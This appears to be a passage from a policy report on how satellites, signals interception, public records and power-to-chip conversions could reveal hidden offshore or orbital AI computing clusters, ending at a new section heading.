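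The generators show how much power the site could produce. Turbines come in a limited number of models with published ratings, and each needs a large air intake and an exhaust stack. The operator of an isolated site has little reason to buy far more generators than the site can use, apart from spares, so their total rating approximates the site's capacity. A site with 140 MW of turbines might keep 40 MW in reserve. If the power vessel also supplied a town or an oil field, the rating would be only an upper limit on the site's capacity.

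A simple gas turbine releases exhaust at around 500°C, much hotter than cooling water, and most of its 150 MW of waste heat leaves through the stack. Clear gas emits little infrared light at the wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere, so a satellite would mainly detect the hot metal around it. At 4 micrometres, metal at 500°C is about 2,600 times as bright as sea at 15°C, compared with 21 times at 11 micrometres. SatVu's shorter wavelengths are therefore well suited to identifying stacks in use. Plants that recover their exhaust heat have much cooler stacks.

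Engines and turbines also produce nitrogen dioxide, which Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite maps daily in pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km. Its data can reveal plumes from individual large ships. But a modern gas turbine is fairly clean. At 40 grams of nitrogen oxides per gigajoule of fuel, the 100 MW plant would emit 10 grams per second, while a container ship with a 40 MW diesel engine could emit about 150 grams per second. The barge's plume would stay in one place, so analysts could average many days of data, but it might still be too faint to detect in a busy shipping lane. A barge with diesel generators would be much easier to detect.

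### Wind, cables, waves and reactors

Analysts can count wind turbines and measure their rotors in satellite images. Offshore turbines are usually rated at 300 to 450 watts per square metre of the circle their blades sweep, so a rotor 200 metres across indicates roughly 9 to 14 MW. Because wind is intermittent, a farm might average 40 per cent of its rating. A computing cluster that draws 100 MW continuously would therefore need about 250 MW of turbines, along with batteries, a grid connection or generators for calm days.

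A wind farm's total rated capacity gives a reasonable upper limit on the computing it can power if the farm is isolated, but is of little use if the farm also feeds the grid. Knapp reports more than 50 turbines around Lingang. If each were rated at 4 MW, together they could produce 200 MW, nearly ninety times what the first phase of the data centre uses.

The voltage and thickness of a power cable from shore limit what it can carry. For the three-phase current that grids use, the maximum power is

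P = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage and I is the current in amperes. Each of Lingang's two main cables operates at 35 kilovolts. If each can carry 400 amperes, a modest figure for a submarine cable, either one could supply 24 MW, the centre's entire planned capacity. At 800 amperes it could supply 48 MW. The cables therefore cannot settle whether Lingang has 2.3 MW of computers or 24.

The station where a cable comes ashore may be more informative. Transformers lose a small part of the power they handle as heat, so they warm up as the load increases. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used thermal images of Yongbyon that showed a warm switchyard and warm water, which together suggested that the new reactor was in testing or early operation. Heat at a shore station could similarly show that power was flowing through the transformers, but an analyst would still have to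 establish that the power was going out to sea.

Wave-powered vessels have no fuel, exhaust or cable. Their size and the local waves limit their power. Waves 3 metres high that arrive every 9 seconds carry about 40 kilowatts per metre of crest. In theory, a device that bobs up and down can capture energy from a width of up to the wavelength divided by 2π, about 20 metres here. That would provide 800 kilowatts, four times what Panthalassa plans for Ocean 4 and 27 times the output of Ocean 3, so the limit is too loose to give a good estimate of a vessel's output. Measuring heat doesn't help either, because a 200-kilowatt vessel could warm at most half a Landsat pixel by 1°C. Once analysts have a published or measured output for one vessel, they can estimate the fleet's total power far better by counting the vessels.

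A marine reactor needs no fuel deliveries for years and gives off no exhaust, but it would release more heat into the water than any other source. At an efficiency of 33 per cent, it would produce about 300 MW of heat to generate 100 MW of electricity. Its condensers would put 200 MW into the sea, and the computers would add the other 100 MW. The upper bound on the warm patch would triple to 7.5 square kilometres. Atomarine plans to replace its gas vessels with nuclear ones eventually. Russia has operated a 70 MW floating nuclear power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, since 2019. If a cluster used a known type of reactor, the reactor's rating would set a firm upper limit on the power available.

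| Power source | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Fuel deliveries over months | Average power used, if the efficiency is known |
| Gas turbines | Number and model | Close to capacity at an isolated site, otherwise an upper limit |
| Wind farm | Number and size of rotors | Upper limit, very loose if the farm also feeds a grid |
| Cable from shore | Voltage, thickness, warm transformers | Upper limit, and whether power is flowing |
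| Wave devices | Hull size and local waves | Very loose upper limit |
| Marine reactor | Type, warm water | Upper limit, and possibly whether it is running |

### Thermal images of data centres on land

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre thermal image of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu calls the site a data centre, and its owner uses it to mine Bitcoin. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu says their temperatures show which parts of the campus are active and which are dormant. SatVu has not published an estimate of the site's power or a comparison with the owner's records, so the image is better evidence of activity than of capacity.

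A single image also shows a site at only one moment. SatVu hopes a future constellation will offer up to 20 visits a day, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). That would let analysts follow changes in load, at least in clear weather.

Landsat can detect the heat of a large data centre too. Images of the QTS Atlanta 1 site from the first half of 2022 show the building warmer than its surroundings. But the Sun also warms a large roof, so a convincing test would need images of the same building with its computers off, or of a similar building without computers.

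Bernstein's study of the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Ohio comes closer to such a test. The plant had three very large buildings full of machinery. In a Landsat image from February 1991, when all three were in use, they looked about equally bright. By 1994 operators had shut down 85 to 90 per cent of the equipment in one building, and in an image from March of that year its roof emitted less heat than the other two. The image quality was too uncertain for Bernstein to conclude that the method could reliably detect such a change.

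Weather caused much of the difficulty. Bernstein calculated that the machinery would typically keep the roofs 10 to 15°C warmer than the air, that sunlight could add as much again, and that a wind of 6.7 metres per second could cool them by about 15°C. Of some 200 archived images taken over ten years, only 50 were intact and clear enough to use. Bernstein recommended using thermal images to justify sending inspectors, but not to replace them.

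Wind of that strength is normal at sea, so a warm deck would often look cooler than a warm roof on land. Water is a better background, however, because its temperature is much more even than that of fields and car parks. The 120-metre reference barge would cover less than half the area of one Landsat pixel but about 340 of SatVu's pixels.

The barge would also use about 24 kilowatts per square metre of deck, whereas Portsmouth typically used about 2.6 kilowatts per square metre of building, by Zhang and von Hippel's figures. Most of Portsmouth's heat left through cooling towers. Even if only a tenth of the barge's heat escaped into the air, as the estimate in *Computing at Sea* suggests it might, parts of the deck could be very warm.

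Transformers and switchgear are the features in SatVu's image most likely to be visible on a barge with its electrical plant on deck. Generators and their exhaust stacks would be even hotter. The barge would lack chillers, the most direct sign that a building on land is cooling computers. A thermal camera could therefore show that the barge was handling a lot of power, but not what the power was for.

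An owner could also hide some of the heat. According to Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the walls and roof of the older Yongbyon reactor building stopped showing any heat after North Korea renovated the outside in 2025, probably because of insulating panels. The cooling water still showed that the reactor was running. A barge owner could insulate the deck, put the transformers below it and cool them with seawater, but a gas-powered barge would still have to release its hot exhaust somewhere.

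## What communications traffic reveals

Heat and power supply can show that a facility is running, but not what it is running. Its communications might reveal more about the workload, because a cluster is of little use unless data goes in and results come out. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading that data, but does not necessarily hide its volume, its timing or the transmitter's location.

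The volume and timing of traffic can reveal a good deal even when the content is encrypted. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets were often enough to identify the topic of a chatbot conversation. An operator can defend against this by filling the gaps with meaningless data, so that the link looks equally busy all day. This padding costs little on a private cable but more on a satellite link, where capacity is expensive.

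### How much data one site needs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 4 bytes each, a training set of 20 trillion tokens is 80 terabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second would deliver it in about 18 hours, and the site could then train for months with almost no communications traffic. It would have to send out the finished model at the end. Sending a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 2 bytes each, would take 27 minutes over the same link.

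Operators can avoid even this traffic. Eighty terabytes fit on three large solid-state drives, which a crew could load before a barge left port. For satellites, NSDPI describes physically carrying training results back to Earth as the most secure method, though a slow one. A ship could also receive its data from a satellite broadcast without transmitting anything.

Serving users requires a permanent link, but the link can have low bandwidth. At four bytes per token, a million tokens per second take 32 megabits per second, about as much as six high-definition video streams. That is enough for 20,000 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each. Actual traffic could be much larger, because servers often send each token in its own packet with addressing and encryption data. At 200 bytes per token, the same output would need 1.6 gigabits per second, fifty times as much. But models that reason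 before answering may generate thousands of tokens that never leave the site.

Video is the main exception. A generated high-definition stream takes about 5 megabits per second, so 10,000 streams would need 50 gigabits per second. A site that analyses live camera feeds needs a similar inbound flow. An analyst who knew that a site only generated video could estimate its output from its traffic, but the computing needed for each second of video would still depend on the model. Heavy video traffic is also weak evidence of an AI cluster, because ordinary streaming services send a lot of video using few AI chips.

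### Training spread over several sites

A cluster made up of many ships or satellites has to exchange data throughout training. In the conventional method, each site holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text. After every step, which may last only seconds, the sites average their updates to the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years over connections with 60 megabits per second of upload capacity.

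Companies that train across several sites have therefore planned very large links. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a dedicated 57.6 terabit-per-second link between two data centres 300 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run over 23 sites connected by a 4,800 km fibre network. Such a purpose-built network would be good evidence that the sites formed one cluster.

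The lack of a high-capacity link would be only weak evidence against distributed training, because newer methods need far less capacity. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Epoch AI reports that sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. Sites can also reduce traffic by rounding each number to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes.

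*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version of distributed training in which the sites do not wait for one another. The table gives the link speed, in gigabits per second, that would keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | 8 sites, 1-second steps | 8 sites, 5-second steps | 2 sites, 5-second steps |
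|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 198 | 40 | 23 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 3.3 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The traffic needed for the same model varies by a factor of almost 2,000. Shorter steps require more traffic because the sites exchange data more often. A site with five times as many chips could finish each step in one second instead of five, which would take about five times the traffic. Or it could keep the steps at five seconds, process five times as much text in each, and send no more data than before.

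Real training runs have confirmed that low-bandwidth links can work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the post that announced the method, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the large-scale training run with the most extreme compression so far. Up to 20 sites at a time, most of them with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the ordinary internet. In each round, the sites computed for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. That ratio implies an update of about 2 gigabytes, so each site sent an average of only 12 megabits per second. Each site received about 200 megabits per second because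 it had to download the other sites' updates.

The size of the 2-gigabyte update depends on the model's parameter count and the compression method, not on the number of chips. A site with 8,000 chips and a site with eight could both send an update of this size every 20 minutes. Traffic volume is therefore a poor measure of computing capacity, whether the chips are training a model or serving text.

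Spreading training across sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing for the same result. Slow links also leave chips idle. In tests reported in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), chips running standard DiLoCo were busy only 53 per cent of the time at 200 megabits per second and 36 per cent at 100.

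It is unclear how much further compression can go. Douillard and colleagues found that using 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09 per cent, but using 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. Lidin and colleagues did use 2 bits, but their method saves whatever it leaves out of one update and adds it to later ones. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a link over 1,000 km of fibre and found that a model needed 5 bits per number and could miss 2 per cent of the exchanges. That model had only 22,000 parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

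The largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computing used by the largest runs of any kind. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a shortage of chips, not bandwidth, and a government with plenty of chips would not have that problem. There is also some precedent for training on hundreds of small units, as a fleet of wave-powered vessels would. *Agora* (2026) describes 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The computers joined and left throughout, and each held only part of the model.

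The timing of the traffic might reveal more than its volume. If twenty sites all exchanged data for 70 seconds every 21 minutes, an analyst monitoring several of them would have good reason to think they were training a model together. But Decoupled DiLoCo sends a different piece of the model at every step, which produces a nearly even flow, and padding could hide any remaining pattern.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using link capacity as a safeguard instead. Inspectors would limit the external connections of a group of chips to enough capacity for users' text but too little for training updates. This requires physical access to the chips, so it is not a remote method. The limit would probably also have to be very tight, since each site training Covenant-72B sent out less data than the million-token text service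 above.

### Radio links

A vessel far from shore, such as one of Panthalassa's, needs a satellite link, which for now usually means radio. Its terminal aims a narrow beam at the satellite. At 14 gigahertz, a common frequency for satellite internet, an antenna 50 cm wide produces a beam about 2.5 degrees wide, or some 24 km across at an altitude of 550 km. Another state's satellite receives the full signal only while it is inside that beam. Outside the beam, it receives leakage that is typically a thousandth as strong or weaker. This may still be enough to locate the terminal, because the satellite does not have to decode the signal to do so.

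Satellites locate a communications transmitter the same way they locate a ship's radar, by comparing when the signal reaches each satellite. The difference in arrival time between two satellites places the transmitter on a line across the Earth's surface, and a third satellite provides a second line that crosses the first. *Clock Synchronization and Navigation in the Vicinity of the Earth* notes that assuming the transmitter is on the surface reduces the number of receivers needed. The satellites' motion also shifts the frequency each one receives, and the difference between these shifts gives another line, so two satellites can be enough.

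A single satellite can locate a transmitter from the way the received frequency falls as the satellite passes over. Rescue services have found emergency beacons this way for decades. According to *Comprehensive Review of Doppler Shift Localization Methods* (2026), locating a beacon normally takes three or more passes, or two if a geostationary satellite has measured the beacon's exact frequency.

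The accuracy depends on timing and geometry. For two satellites side by side, the error in position is roughly

e = c × Δt × R / b

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the timing error, R is the distance to the transmitter and b is the distance between the satellites. At a range of 600 km and a separation of 100 km, an error of one microsecond moves the position by 1.8 km, and an error of a tenth of a microsecond moves it by 180 metres. The accuracy of about 1 km that ESA gives for Unseenlabs is in the same range. Either would be good enough to point a high-resolution camera.

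How hard a transmitter is to locate depends partly on the kind of signal it sends. In *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit*, Pojani, Tegedor and Fortuny-Guasch (2026) used one small satellite to locate a jammer whose position they knew, during a test in Norway. Their method simplifies the recordings so that a satellite's own computer can process them. It suits steady tones and tones that sweep up and down in frequency, but the researchers expect it to work poorly on signals that resemble broadband noise, as many modern data links do. To locate the source of a noise-like signal, analysts would need to compare complete recordings from two satellites at every point on a map grid. That takes much more computing and assumes that the transmitter stays still during the recording.

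A successful fix shows that a satellite terminal is at that spot, and thousands of ordinary ships carry one. A fix on a ship in empty ocean with its transponder off would be more interesting. A vessel could also keep its transmissions short. One way to improve a model is to have many computers use it to write answers and send them to a central site, which adjusts the model. In INTELLECT-2, a run of this type by the American company Prime Intellect, the computers writing answers had four times the computing power of those adjusting the model, according to Epoch AI. Ships that wrote answers could receive each new version of the model by broadcast and transmit only text.

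The company that provides the satellite link has much better information than any interceptor. It knows roughly where each terminal is and how much data it sends. A government with authority over that company could demand its records, but a state that wanted to conceal a cluster would presumably use its own satellites.

Radio signals from a computing satellite to the ground are relatively easy to record, because the beam covers an area many kilometres across. In 2025 researchers in California and Maryland pointed an inexpensive dish at 39 geostationary satellites and found unencrypted internet traffic on about half of the links they examined. A careful operator would encrypt its traffic, and could put its ground stations deep inside its own country, where foreign receivers could not get close. Foreign satellites could still pass overhead and try to pick up stray signals.

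The signal can also help identify which of several neighbouring satellites is transmitting. Comparing arrival times requires widely spaced receivers, all within the area the satellite's signal reaches (*StarLoc*, 2026). StarLoc instead uses a few antennas at one site. Tracking radars already provide better orbits for large satellites, so locating satellites by their signals is mainly useful for matching a transmission to an object.

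### Laser links

Satellites like Starmind's would send nearly all their traffic by laser, which leaves much less to intercept. At a typical wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the beam from a 10 cm telescope spreads to only about 40 metres over 1,000 km. In a tight formation like Suncatcher's, the beam would be barely wider than the telescope. There is no air or dust in orbit to scatter the light, so a telescope outside the beam, whether on the ground or on another satellite, would receive almost nothing.

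NSDPI calls lasers more secure than radio because the operator can immediately detect any interruption of the beam. That applies only to an interceptor that blocks the light. Over long distances, most of the light misses the receiving telescope, and an interceptor could in principle collect some of this light without interrupting the link. It would have to stay within tens of metres of a line between two moving satellites, which the operator would probably notice by other means. No interception of a laser link between satellites is publicly known.

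An inspection satellite could provide indirect evidence by photographing the laser terminals. If the photographs showed which way the terminals pointed, analysts might work out which satellites were connected, and so which ones could belong to the same cluster. The number of terminals is a poor guide to traffic, because a single Starlink laser can already carry about 100 gigabits per second. That is more than a hundred times what the 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo needed between eight sites.

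A laser link to the ground is somewhat more exposed. From 600 km up, the same beam would be about 23 metres wide at the surface, so an interceptor would have to be practically next to the receiving station. Air and dust scatter a little of the light, so a sensitive detector farther away might pick up that the link was on, but measuring the volume of data that way would be much harder. Cloud blocks the beam, so an operator who relied on lasers would need stations in several places with different weather, or enough storage on board to hold the data until the sky cleared. Satellites could photograph those stations, although a station with a small telescope dome looks much like an observatory.

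### Subsea cables

Data cables give off nothing that a satellite could detect, but during the Cold War a copper cable could be tapped from outside. In 1971 divers from an American submarine placed a recorder around a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and it picked up the signals without piercing the casing. The operation went on for about a decade, until a former American intelligence employee sold the secret.

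Optical fibre has no such field around it. An interceptor has to open the cable and bend the fibre until light escapes, or get access to the equipment where the cable comes ashore. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, showed that the British agency GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables, largely at landing points in Britain. GCHQ kept the content for three days and records of who had contacted whom for 30 days. A foreign agency could not tap Lingang's cables at landing points in its own country, because they run only to the Chinese coast.

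Even a successful tap might not reveal the volume of traffic. Optical equipment sends a continuous stream of light even when there is no data to carry. If the operator encrypts the whole stream, and not just the messages inside it, idle periods look the same as busy ones.

There may be secret interception techniques that work better than any of these. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group signals intelligence with human and cyber sources in one of six possible layers of verification. They note that a state may be able to use such intelligence without anyone else's cooperation, but rate its effectiveness as unclear. Other governments would find the intelligence hard to check, because publishing an intercept would reveal how an agency had obtained it.

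### Public records

Some evidence about communications requires no interception. Governments file the frequencies and orbits of planned satellites with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, to prevent interference between systems. Filings can appear years before a launch, which gives analysts time to prepare. But they are a poor guide to what will be launched. In 2021, for example, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites.

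These rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequencies of laser light. A constellation that sent its data by laser would have to file only for its radio links, which might carry nothing but commands and status reports. A state could also transmit without filing. It would then have no protection from interference, and other operators might notice its signals, but a few brief transmissions could easily escape attention.

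Ground stations abroad are harder to keep secret than those at home, because the host government knows about them. NSDPI counts 18 Chinese stations in other countries for tracking and commanding satellites, obtained through 26 cooperation agreements. Such a network shows where a state can communicate with its satellites, but not which satellites carry computers. Satellites that relay data to one another by laser could also operate with only a few stations at home.

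Subsea cables often leave more records. Coastal states can set conditions for cables that enter their territorial waters, and they mark cables on charts so that ships do not anchor on them. A permit for a heavy power cable and a data cable to the same empty patch of sea would be a strong clue. But any state may lay cables on the high seas without a permit, and a cable from a state's coast to its own barge may appear only in that state's files.

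Internet routing data is the easiest of these records to obtain. Networks constantly announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and public archives save the announcements. A new data centre that serves the public may appear in these archives as a new network or a new block of addresses. If it connects through an existing company network or uses a private link, the archives may show no change.

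Outsiders can also measure how quickly a server replies. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the server is no more than 400 km away. Outsiders could not use this method to tell whether a server was at Lingang or in Shanghai, because 10 km of cable adds only a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip. The delay to a server in orbit might change as the satellite moved, but the operator could hide this by having a computer on the ground answer first.

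If an operator declares nothing, a missing entry in any of these records may mean either that there is no cluster or that nobody reported it. The records are more useful for checking a particular object. A satellite that transmits on frequencies no government has filed, or a moored barge with an uncharted cable, deserves a closer look. Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and because chips at many separate sites can increasingly work as one cluster.

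## From megawatts to computing capacity

Analysts can estimate a facility's power from most of the evidence described so far, such as the area of a satellite's solar array, the fuel a barge burns or the rating of its turbines. A limit on AI computing would more likely be written in chips or calculations per second, so analysts have to convert power into computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI has published such conversions for data centres on land since November 2025, and its results are the best public test of how well the conversions work.

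### From fans to chips

The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with a lead, usually a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. Researchers then look for the site in satellite images. The combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a large AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small ones. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24. Counting them takes images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit occupies. The power of the computers follows from this:

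IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling also removes. To estimate a site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies its IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their total cooling capacity under the model is 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons (547 cubic metres) per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute can remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, which implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, within 1 per cent of the estimate from the photograph. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, the building's computers could draw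 roughly 175 to 210 MW.

The last step is from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the other computing equipment in the building. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

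Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Conversions can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Nvidia's data sheets normally give a doubled speed that applies only to calculations with many zeros, and because people in the industry often call a single B200 chip a "GB200", which is Nvidia's name for a pair.

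### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For a site with 100 MW, most estimates would fall between about 71 and 140 MW. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. However, they had already adjusted the model to fit those figures, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

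The large errors come from misidentifying the equipment. The researchers' cooling-tower model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers rather than cooling towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

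A barge cooled by seawater would have no visible fans either. The method carries over better to orbit, where an analyst can measure a radiator's area instead of counting fans.

On land, the researchers can also check one kind of evidence against another. For Abilene, they had six estimates of total power per building, drawn from substations, gas turbines, cooling units, chips and published statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW. They can also use air-quality permits, which list backup generators whose combined rating often matches the site's peak power. This method won't work for satellites, which have no diesel generators, and it may not work for a barge in international waters, which may not need a permit from any authority that publishes them.

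The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examined two sites in detail, including Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which had a published capacity of 300 MW and 200,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's models gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, or 133,000 to 333,000 chips at the published ratio of 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the comparison is not an independent test of the method.

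The other site was a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Analysts can thus use photographs to correct an owner's claims about construction, and the report suggests that images of open foundations might also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold. Images of a hull in a shipyard might show the same before workers close the deck.

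### What the search on land misses

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 sites with about 15 per cent of the total, and the database now has 96 sites.

The 46 per cent is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and much of what is missing may be easy to see. The figure is also a poor guide to how many hidden sites a satellite search would find, because nearly all the leads came from people talking about the sites. The New York Times first alerted the researchers to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. They then searched Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they had already identified a similar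 Amazon site in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

A secret site would have no press release and probably no public permit. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from imagery alone without knowing where to look, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites, especially those under 100 MW. The reference barge is right at that threshold and has an unfamiliar form.

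Fast construction adds to the difficulty. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 facilities building by building, reports that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW data centres in under 12 months. It puts the country's total data-centre capacity at over 24 GW, but published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Because estimates vary this much even for ordinary buildings on land, many of them owned by listed companies, a published total is a poor baseline for judging whether any capacity is missing.

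### How much computing 100 MW supports

Nvidia's own server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1,454 watts per chip, so the 100 MW reference cluster could run about 69,000 H100s. The newer B200 draws 1,200 watts alone, and Epoch AI's combined overhead of 1.74 raises that to 2,088 watts per chip. The same cluster could run 48,000 B200s, but each does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the total is 121,000 H100-equivalents.

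The table repeats the calculation for other hardware and for 10,000 satellites of 100 kW each, 1 GW in total. The B300 row assumes 140 kW for a cabinet of 72 chips. The last two rows scale the computing-to-power ratios that Epoch AI gives for real sites.

| Hardware | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | H100-equivalents in 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 69,000 | 0.69 million |
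| Nvidia B200 | 48,000 | 121,000 | 1.21 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 45,000 | 114,000 | 1.14 million |
| Amazon chips, as at New Carlisle, Indiana | not given | 79,000 | 0.79 million |
| Huawei Ascend chips, as at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | not given | 48,000 | 0.48 million |

The same heat can therefore come from 48,000 H100-equivalents or from more than 120,000. With B200s, each satellite would carry 48 chips, the fleet would have slightly more computing capacity than Colossus 2, and the barge would have about a ninth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW, and Epoch AI ranks it as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

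Huawei's Horinger site shows that power can be a misleading guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power and 7 per cent of its computing capacity. Much of the difference comes from less efficient chips, and some comes from an assumption that only about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied.

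The ratio also changes with time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) assumes that chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, so 100 MW would support twice as much computing after about 2.3 years. A barge owner could bring the hull into port and replace its H100s with B200s, which would increase its computing capacity by 76 per cent without changing how much fuel it burned or how much heat it released into the water.

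The chips in a satellite are hard to replace after launch, so the launch date, which tracking networks record, sets a firm limit on how new they can be. Failed chips also stay aboard, so an estimate based on how many chips a fleet could hold at launch will become too high as the fleet ages. Measuring the fleet's heat would avoid that error, because failed chips draw no power and so produce no heat.

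Even a correct count of H100-equivalents does not fully measure computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit but cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Slow memory or a slow network can hold up a chip, and some models run on 4-bit numbers. The B300 looks no better than the B200 in the table because Nvidia mainly improved its memory and 4-bit speed, which the unit does not count. This omission matters because the B300 is a major product. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, compared with less than 10 per cent for the H100.

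### What the chips are for

All these figures assume that the facility runs AI chips, which its power use alone cannot establish. On a barge, 100 MW of Bitcoin-mining chips would count as zero H100-equivalents, and a hall of ordinary servers for websites and databases would count as very few. On land, cooling gives some indication of whether a facility runs AI chips, although mining chips also need dense cooling. At Horinger, Epoch AI distinguished two zones with enough cooling for AI from a third without it.

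Training and serving are harder still to tell apart, because the same chips can do both. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the matter, describes a plan by the Chinese company DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. At the ratio implied by Epoch AI's projections for the same chip at Horinger, they would amount to about 78,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them, but it could switch them to training without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Power use might offer a hint, since user demand rises and falls over the day while a training run can stay steady for weeks. But an operator could easily fill the hours of low demand with other work.

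It is also often unclear who is using a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity in China and rents nearly all of that share. This uncertainty affects estimates of a site's computing capacity as well as judgments about who is responsible for it. Epoch AI infers which chips a site uses from who owns them, so analysts who know only the landlord may assume the wrong ones.

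Finally, a building may be half empty, or its computers may be idle. Imagery can sometimes show that a site is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured smears on the fans, which appear because the satellite records each colour of the moving blades at a slightly different moment. Neither sign shows how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a site whose computers average 100 MW might have 125 to 167 MW installed.

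### Counting the servers at Lingang

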